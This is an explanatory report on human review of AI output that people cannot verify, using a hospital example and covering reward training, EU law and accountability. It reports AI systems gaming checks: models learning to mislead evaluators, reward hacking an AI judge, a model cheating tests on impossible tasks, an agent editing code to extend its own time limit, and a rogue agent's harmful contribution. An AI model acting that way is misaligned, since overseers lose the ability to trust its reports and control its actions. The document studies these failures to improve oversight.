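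The replication covered one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations. The programming result seems more reliable. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut off during training, but Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if such faults explained most of the effect. They also agree that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in products trained on users' feedback.

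Together, the experiments fit both results in the hospital example. Training improved the work when the AI could find the right answer and the judge had what it needed to recognise it. When neither was true, approval could rise without the work improving. The size of the effect in 2024 is a poor guide to its size in today's much more capable models, but an organisation with a wide epistemic gap has good reason to worry about the second case.

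### Protecting the judge during training

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied the same problem with an AI judge. They trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, rewarding it when a weaker Gemini model accepted its solutions. The judge stayed the same during training, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results. As training continued, the judge accepted more solutions, but its verdicts became less reliable and the solver's accuracy declined.

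The researchers then added a critic and rewarded it more the more often the judge rejected the solution. The same model learned to play both solver and critic. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

The two-point gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling. This matters because an organisation without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so it would not know when to stop training.

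The critic could mislead the judge too. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every case, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a difficult point. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training without a restriction of this kind will probably teach the players to exploit the judge. Their judge was a program and their problems had definite answers, so the experiment does not show that a critic would protect human reviewers in the same way.

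Using several judges without an opponent may only delay the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a group of AI models jointly scored another model's answers to school mathematics problems. That model's accuracy rose at first, then fell while the joint score kept rising. It had learned patterns of reasoning that most of the judges scored highly even when the answer was wrong. A panel of doctors with similar training could share a weakness in the same way.

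### How undetected errors can add up in safety research

The hospital will eventually discover some of the errors it missed, because patients come back and pharmacists call with questions. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) are concerned with research where people may discover errors too late. They imagine AI agents doing a growing share of the research into whether the next AI system is safe. People or agents combine the results into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new system is not scheming (covertly pursuing an aim of its own). A developer that trusts a mistaken assessment may deploy a dangerous system.

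Their argument assumes that the agents doing the research are not scheming either. Even then, researchers cannot test the new system by putting it where it could do serious harm. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much the results reveal about its behaviour elsewhere. People often get such judgments wrong, and in the same direction. If developers train agents on people's judgments, the agents will learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, so most of the remaining mistakes will be ones that reviewers miss.

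Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test to the system being tested. A reviewer might check the statistics carefully and never look at the file name. Some arguments may also use concepts that reviewers cannot follow.

An assessment can be badly overconfident even if every study in it is sound given its assumptions. Suppose researchers start with a 20% probability that a system is scheming, and ten studies each double the odds that it is not. If the studies are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.02%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and there is still a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the studies provide no evidence. The probability of scheming is then about 2%, some 80 times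 higher. Another hundred studies based on the same theory would hardly reduce that probability.

AI agents make this mistake more likely because they can produce far more studies than people can, and agents with the same training will tend to share assumptions. Some links between studies are obvious, such as a shared technique, but others may be invisible to everyone involved.

Bowkis and colleagues concede that human research has errors too, and that people can still catch many AI errors fairly easily. Some of their evidence concerns these easily caught errors. They report that when the model Claude Opus 4.7 faced impossible programming tasks, it tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. This is good evidence that AI systems will satisfy a check without doing the work, but weaker evidence that reviewers will fail to notice, since the researchers who reported the cheating noticed it.

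The best reply is that the alternative is human research, which also contains errors, may be no better, and will be slower. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* cites an influential 2006 paper on Alzheimer's disease that contained clear evidence of fraud, yet helped guide the field for nearly 20 years. According to the article, Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, thinks developers do not have to solve the whole problem at once. They first need a system that is as good as people at this research and that people trust more than themselves. They could test its judgment on finished projects whose results it has not seen, and hand over work gradually. Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research told Transformer that if AI progress speeds up, "you don't have better options."

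This is a strong case for using AI in safety research, but it does not make the assessment more accurate. If the risk is 2%, having no better research method does not justify reporting 0.02%. Testing on finished projects is also most informative while people can still tell good research from bad. Leike said in January that the field was still working "on easy mode" because its models were not yet really superhuman.

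### Modelling what reviewers believe

Lang and Forré propose to correct the feedback instead of the reviewers. They would work out what a reviewer thought the AI had done, then apply the rating to that. In the robot-hand example, a good rating shows that people value grasping the ball, even though the hand was only in front of the ball.

They describe each output by its features. Let tᵢ be the degree to which feature i is really present, bᵢ the degree to which the reviewer believes it is present, and vᵢ the value the reviewer puts on it. Then

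true value = Σ tᵢvᵢ and reviewer's rating = Σ bᵢvᵢ

Ordinary training treats a reviewer's rating as the true value of what the AI did. If developers know what the reviewer believed had happened, they can use the ratings to calculate how much the reviewer values each outcome, then reward the AI for the outcome that really occurred. Suppose the hand is only in front of the ball, but a reviewer is 90% sure that it has grasped the ball and gives it 9 points. Ordinary training rewards the hand with those 9 points. With the belief model, 9 = 0.9v, where v is the value of a real grasp, so a real grasp is worth 10 points and this hand gets none.

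The method needs a good account of the reviewers' beliefs, but nobody can list every concept a doctor uses to judge a letter. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal workings of a capable AI model to represent what is really there, and an adapted version of the model to represent what the reviewer sees. For example, developers could instruct the model to think like a typical evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version that might have blind spots similar to the reviewer's. Lang and Forré call this step the most speculative part of their proposal, and their paper is theoretical and includes no experiment on real reviewers. The proposal also assumes that the capable model can recognise the truth when the reviewer can't.

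The equations also imply that reviewers must notice every important kind of problem at least some of the time. If doctors never notice a missing allergy, b is zero for that feature in every letter, and their ratings would be the same whether they considered the omission harmless or deadly. The hospital could get doctors to notice missing allergies by pointing them out in a few letters and recording the verdicts, but it could not do this for an error that nobody has thought of.

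### Persuasion during a review

An AI system can mislead reviewers even if it never learned from their verdicts. For the story questions in Wen and colleagues' experiment, the reward models learned from ratings by people other than the evaluators, but the trained model still misled the evaluators. Arguments that persuade one group will often persuade another. So even if a hospital keeps its doctors' verdicts out of training, the supplier's model could still mislead them using what it learned elsewhere.

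Persuasion can sometimes improve judgments. Lang and Forré cite experiments in which more persuasive AI debaters helped judges find the truth. This may be because each debater faced an opponent. In the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, people also did better after reading a debate than after questioning a single adviser.

Checking quotations for reviewers may also matter. Chandna and colleagues note that earlier debate experiments used a tool to confirm that each quotation appeared in the story. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study had to check quotations themselves, within three minutes. Telling reviewers that an AI wrote the argument is not enough, since such labels did not make messages less persuasive in the survey experiment by Gallegos and colleagues.

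Reviewers can still stop harmful work in practice. AISI's *Incident Report* and SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) report that in July 2026 a software maintainer refused a harmful contribution from an AI agent that AISI was testing, after an outside student warned the maintainer.

### Practical rules for using reviewers' verdicts

The hospital should ask its supplier whether doctors' approvals, rejections and edits are used for training. If they are, the hospital should retest the review with new planted errors after each round of training, and keep the planted letters and the verdicts on them out of training.

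Some reviewers' verdicts should also stay out of training. If approval rises from 90% to 98% among the doctors whose verdicts train the AI but stays at 90% among the others, the AI has probably learned the first group's habits. If approval rises in both groups, the letters may have improved, or both groups may have the same blind spot. The hospital needs a better check, not just different reviewers, to find out which. It could give a few auditors the full patient record and much more time, or wait to see what happens to the patients.

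An audit of this kind should count each type of error separately, because a rise in one type can be harder to detect in the total. In the example where subtle errors double, the share of approved letters that are wrong rises from 2.8% to 3.7%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, the hospital would need to audit about 6,000 approved letters from before the training and 6,000 from after it. The share with subtle errors rises from 1.9% to 3.6%, and the hospital would need only about 1,500 letters from each period to have the same chance of detecting that.

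When a machine or a later event can establish the right answer, developers should train the AI on that answer instead of on reviewers' approval. Otherwise, they should use only verdicts on work that the reviewer was able to judge. Training on P15's approval of the Go code would have taught an agent to write code that looks legitimate to someone who doesn't know Go. A verdict of "I can't judge this" should not count as approval, and reviewers should have a way to reward an AI for admitting that it lacks information. Reviewers should have the source material the AI used before they give a verdict, and software should already have checked any quotations.

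Developers should choose between versions of a model by their accuracy on cases with known answers, and keep those cases out of training. A version that wins more approval but does worse on these cases should not replace the old one. If the hospital cannot afford the audits and its supplier will not share such results, it can refuse to let its doctors' verdicts be used in training. The letters would improve less, but the doctors would no longer help train the AI on the errors they miss.

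## Approving, refusing and answering for output that nobody could verify

Even with good reviewers and careful tests, a hospital will sometimes receive work that nobody there can judge. Suppose an AI system analyses the records of 9,000 intensive care patients and proposes a new rule for dosing heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause bleeding if the dose is too high. The system predicts that the new rule would prevent a third of the clots without causing more bleeding. The hospital's pharmacist confirms that the calculations are correct and that no dose exceeds the hospital's maximum. But the rule combines 40 measurements in a way that neither the pharmacist nor the doctors can follow, so the pharmacist reports being unable to judge it.

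The hospital still has to choose a rule. Suppose 400 patients a year receive heparin, and under the current rule 6% form a clot and 3% bleed seriously. If the system is right, the new rule would prevent eight clots a year. If the new rule instead prevents no clots and doubles the bleeding, it would cause 12 more serious bleeds a year. If these are the only possibilities and a clot is as bad as a bleed, the new rule is the better choice only if the system is more than 60% likely to be right. Nobody at the hospital has a sound basis for saying whether that likelihood is 40% or 80%.

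### Five ways to respond

| Choice | Evidence it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the output | A tolerable alternative | The alternative does more harm than the output would have done |
| Ask someone more expert or independent | Signs that this person can judge work of this kind | The expert can't judge it either, or shares the AI's mistaken assumption |
| Use it only where the effect is reversible | A tested way to undo the effect, and a warning that comes in time | The action is reversible but the harm is not |
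| Use it within limits and watch the results | A measure that would soon reveal harm, a stopping rule, and limits the AI cannot change | The harm is too rare or too slow to show up |
| Accept it on the system's track record | Graded results from the same version on similar work | The new task is different, or the earlier successes were luck |

Refusal is a sensible default when current practice is tolerable, because nobody has to judge the output. Its harms are easy to overlook, though. The hospital would investigate a bleed under the new rule, but nobody would blame the refusal for eight clots a year, since patients had clots before. Refusal is also harder to justify for a patient with no other treatments left.

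The hospital could send the rule to a specialist in drug dosing. It should first test whether the specialist can tell apart older dosing rules that later succeeded or failed in trials. It could also ask another hospital to test the predicted benefit on its own records. That check would catch a pattern that was only a coincidence in the first hospital's data, but it might not catch a bias that both sets of records share. For example, if doctors at both hospitals give lower doses to patients who already look likely to bleed, low doses will seem more dangerous than they are.

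Heparin wears off within hours and has an antidote, so a wrong dose can be reversed, but a bleed into the brain that it causes may not be. The hospital can avoid this risk at first by having the software calculate doses that nobody gives, while doctors continue with the current rule. The pharmacist can then look for patients whose two doses differ widely. This would expose some dangerous recommendations but would not show whether patients do better on the new doses.

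Only patients who receive the new doses can show that. With ethical approval and patients' consent, the hospital could try the rule on 50 patients, leave out those at high risk of bleeding, and test everyone's blood every six hours. The blood tests would quickly reveal doses that are far too strong, but a trial this small could not rule out a moderate increase in harm, because serious bleeds are rarer and harder to interpret. If the hospital stops at the third serious bleed, it will stop a rule that is no worse than the current one about 19% of the time, and a rule that doubles the bleeding only about 58% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, it would need about 750 patients on each rule, which is nearly four years' worth.

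The limits also have to be outside the AI's control. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes the company Sakana AI's test of its AI Scientist, a system for automating research. When experiments ran past their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit. The hospital should set the maximum dose on the drug pump, where the dosing software cannot change it.

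A track record can mislead if it counts only results. Passi and Singh describe a biology laboratory that asked an AI agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated averages for each fly and then for the group. Instead it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin. The scientists found the mistake only when they reviewed the agent's steps. If they had graded only the answer, they would have recorded a success that the agent was unlikely to repeat with a less typical fly.

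Courts have long had to decide whether to rely on experts they could not check. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) quotes US Supreme Court Justice John Paul Stevens on a technical dispute over pollution rules: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Caputo proposes that when agencies use AI, judges should defer to proper audits of the system instead of to the agency's expertise. Each agency would keep a dossier on the system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions, and a significant change to the model would require a new procedure.

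The hospital could adopt the same rule and stop relying on a track record once the supplier updates the model. But an audit needs cases with known answers, so it can't cover a kind of output that nobody has ever been able to grade. Sixty good recommendations about antibiotics would also be weak evidence that the model's recommendations about heparin are good.

The hospital should refuse general use of the heparin rule for now, have another hospital repeat the analysis, and run the software without acting on its doses. If nothing alarming turns up, it can begin a small trial and join other hospitals for a larger one. The track record may help the hospital decide whether the rule is worth a trial, but should not replace one.

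### What a sign-off record should contain

If a patient bleeds during the trial, investigators will need to know the grounds on which the hospital approved it. A signature and a date are not enough. A useful record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | Heparin dosing rule, with the exact version of the model that produced it |
| Decision | Approved for a trial with 50 patients; refused for general use |
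| Checked | 200 doses recalculated; maximum dose confirmed; predicted benefit also found in another hospital's records |
| Not checked | Why the rule combines the measurements as it does; whether it prevents clots in practice; its effect on patients with kidney failure |
| Reviewer | Pharmacist with 11 years in intensive care, who had no part in buying the software |
| Time spent | 6 hours 40 minutes over three days |
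| Material seen | The rule, the AI's report and its stated confidence of 93%, all after the pharmacist had written down an expected result |
| Power to refuse | The pharmacist could block the trial, and only the medical director could overrule this, in writing |
| Still reversible? | Yes; no patient had received a dose under the rule |
| Approval ends | After 50 patients, at the third serious bleed, or when the supplier updates the model |

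The "not checked" entry deserves the most attention because it prevents a limited approval from being mistaken for a general one. For the Go code, P15 would have recorded that the feature ran and each line looked reasonable, but that nobody who knew Go had judged it. P15's employer could then have decided whether that was good enough.

The hospital has to capture some of this information as the reviewer decides. In a European Commission forum discussion, *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, Phiri (2026) asks whether an organisation could show six months later what a clinician saw before overriding an AI recommendation. Royce Priem replies that no later paperwork can reconstruct what was on the screen or whether the clinician could still intervene. Mototsugu Shiraki adds that people can rewrite their reasons afterwards to fit the outcome. These are practitioners' opinions,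 but they are good reason for the hospital to have software save the screen and the time, and to have reviewers write their reasons before anyone knows the result.

A full log of what the AI did cannot replace a short record, because few people will read the log before signing. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The hospital should still keep such logs for investigators.

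### How an auditor could recognise a rubber stamp

A reviewer can fill in a detailed record without doing the work, and an AI system can write hundreds of convincing ones. An auditor needs evidence from a source other than the reviewer, such as software logs that show when the reviewer opened each file. The auditor can also add up the claimed times. Someone who signs 30 records in a four-hour shift and claims 25 minutes for each has claimed 12.5 hours of work.

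The auditor can also choose 20 records at random and repeat one check from each. If one record in ten reports a check that nobody did, and repeating the check would expose this, the auditor has an 88% chance of finding at least one of them. A short interview can show whether reviewers understand what they left unchecked.

To check whether reviewers can really refuse, the auditor should look at past refusals and find out whether the work stopped after each one, who overruled the reviewer and why, and what happened to the reviewer afterwards. A formal right to refuse is worth little if the last three people who objected were passed over for their next promotion. McClune (2026), in the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you*, argues that the EU's AI Act requires someone who can override the system, but that workplaces penalise that person.

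A reviewer who never refuses work may have received only good work, so the auditor also needs to plant errors and see whether the reviewer catches them. When nobody can verify the output, the auditor could instead plant something the reviewer can't assess, such as a dosing rule without the data needed to judge it. The reviewer should answer "I can't judge this", because they have no grounds for approving the rule.

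### What European law requires

Two European laws are relevant to these decisions. Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions machines make alone about people. The table follows the text of the GDPR and the European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026. The last column is an interpretation and is not part of either law.

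| Provision | What people must be able to do | Does it presuppose that they can verify the output? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act 14(4)(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it, and detect faults and unexpected performance | Yes, since a fault in the output is invisible to someone who can't tell good output from bad |
| AI Act 14(4)(b) | Stay aware of automation bias | No |
| AI Act 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Partly, since someone can understand a recommended dose without knowing whether it is right |
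| AI Act 14(4)(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Not to have the power, but often to use it well |
| AI Act 14(4)(e) | Intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop | Not to press the button, but often to know when |
| AI Act 14(5) | Have two people separately verify certain biometric identifications | Yes, explicitly |
| GDPR 22(3) | Provide human intervention, and let the person affected give their view and contest the decision | Yes, if the intervention is to be more than a formality |

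Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The article gives no instructions for cases where nobody available understands an output well enough to check it. But the reviewer must be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, so refusing an output because nobody can verify it is consistent with the text.

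The law does not set a standard for successful oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective or when people understand a system's limits well enough. A provider could therefore supply a manual, a warning about automation bias and a stop button without establishing whether anyone can detect a wrong answer.

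The two-person rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. This is stricter than ordinary oversight, but two people comparing the same blurred photograph can make the same mistake. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police could therefore be exempt, even though a false match can lead to an arrest.

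These duties do not apply yet. They were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives later dates. Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as biometrics, employment and education, begin on 2 December 2027. Duties for high-risk systems built into products covered by EU safety legislation begin on 2 August 2028.

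Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that are based solely on automated processing. Ireland's Data Protection Commission lists three exceptions in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*: the person's explicit consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by law. An organisation that relies on consent or a contract must at least offer human intervention and a way to contest the decision. The GDPR sets further conditions for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

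The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer who does very little. To prevent this, guidance from European data protection authorities, quoted in Green (2021), requires more than a "token gesture" from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. By that standard, if a pharmacist signed off on every AI-selected dose without reading it, those decisions would still count as solely automated.

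Lawyers also disagree about how Article 22 works. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) explain in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* that it could be either a prohibition or a right that people have to invoke. If it is only a right, an organisation may automate decisions until someone objects, and people who don't know that a machine made the decision are unlikely to object.

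The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) argues that the proposal would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. Under the proposal, automated decisions could count as necessary for a contract even when a person could make them. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council, which represents national governments, appeared to drop this change. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Four days later, Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) reported that the European Parliament still had no position, so the existing Article 22 remained law.

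### Green's objection to mandatory oversight

Ben Green, who studies public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Green concludes that people cannot do what most of these policies expect of them, and that requiring oversight can make matters worse. The requirement creates a false sense of security, so an agency can adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm by promising that a person will catch its mistakes. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame that person.

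Green's cases include the Wisconsin ruling on COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. The court allowed its use partly because judges would keep their discretion, even though they had no means of checking the program. Another case is Detroit, where the police blamed poor work by investigators after a false facial recognition match led to a wrongful arrest. The investigators may well have worked badly, but blaming them drew attention away from whether the police should have used the technology at all.

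Green proposes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm before using it, by showing that the algorithm suits the decision and providing evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. Laux's institutionalised distrust includes a similar demand for justification.

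One reply to Green is that a law can require human oversight without relying on it alone. Article 14 treats oversight as particularly important for risks that remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements. On paper, a provider therefore cannot excuse a badly built system by saying that a person reviews its output. This holds in practice only if regulators reject systems that look safe only because someone has promised to watch them.

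Another reply is that removing the reviewer would not remove the flaws, and would leave people harmed by a decision with nobody who could change it. This is a good argument for appeals but a weaker one for routine approval, because someone who hears an appeal has a specific complaint to investigate and may receive evidence the machine never had.

Passi and Singh accept much of Green's diagnosis but think users are still necessary. They want the companies that build AI agents and the organisations that deploy them to share responsibility. Builders should make it possible to trace each part of an output to the steps that produced it. Deployers should give reviewers time, training and authority, and should name the people who can halt an agent, withdraw its access, demand a rerun or contest a result. Before adopting a system, deployers should also secure the right to see the relevant logs and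 commission an independent assessment after a failure, so that they don't have to depend on the supplier's goodwill when the supplier has most to lose.

Shared responsibility can become vague, so contracts have to assign specific duties. Sharing responsibility also does not fully answer Green's objection. If nobody can judge the output, giving reviewers more time, better logs and clearer authority may not enable them to judge it. Green's demand for evidence is more useful, because an agency that cannot show that its human check works would have to justify the system on other grounds or do without it.

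### How decision support changes felt responsibility

Passi and Singh use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for failures that others shaped. The design of a system can affect whether people accept that blame. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each watched ten short flights. When the drone got into trouble, they had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. The screen listed six actions, and a simulated AI system left six, four, two or one of them available, depending on the group. It always left the right action available in the first nine flights, but in the tenth, every action led to a crash.

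People with only one available action felt less responsible than people with two, four or six, and felt that they had known less and had less influence on the outcome. Among the groups with two, four and six actions, there was no significant difference in how responsible people felt. The number of actions did not affect how much responsibility people assigned to the AI's developer. According to the paper's abstract, it did not affect how much they assigned to the AI either, but the results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions.

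The restriction improved decisions only when it left people a single action, so that they had nothing to choose between. These people decided more accurately and faster than everyone else, while those with two or four actions did no better than those with six. People rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions. An organisation that cared only about accuracy would have had little reason to keep these people involved.

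Faas and colleagues conclude that people felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice. But no group could have prevented the crash on the last flight, and people who saw two or more available actions still felt more responsible for it than people who saw one. They may have been responding to the appearance of choice. Their answers may also have reflected the first nine flights, where their choices did matter. The participants were not experts, and no real drone was at risk, so the experiment cannot show how a pharmacist would feel after a patient's death.

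If people take responsibility for choices that made no difference, feeling guilty is poor evidence that a reviewer was at fault. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer such pseudo-choices. Both they and Sterz and colleagues think these should not satisfy the AI Act. A hospital would be offering a pseudo-choice if it asked the pharmacist to choose between two heparin rules that the pharmacist could not assess.

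The sign-off record is a fairer basis for assigning responsibility. If a patient bleeds because the pharmacist never made the 200 calculations listed as checked, the pharmacist should answer for that. If the patient bleeds because the supplier changed the model without notice, the supplier should. If the harm came from something listed as not checked, the hospital's leaders should answer for it, because they chose to go ahead knowing that nobody had verified it.
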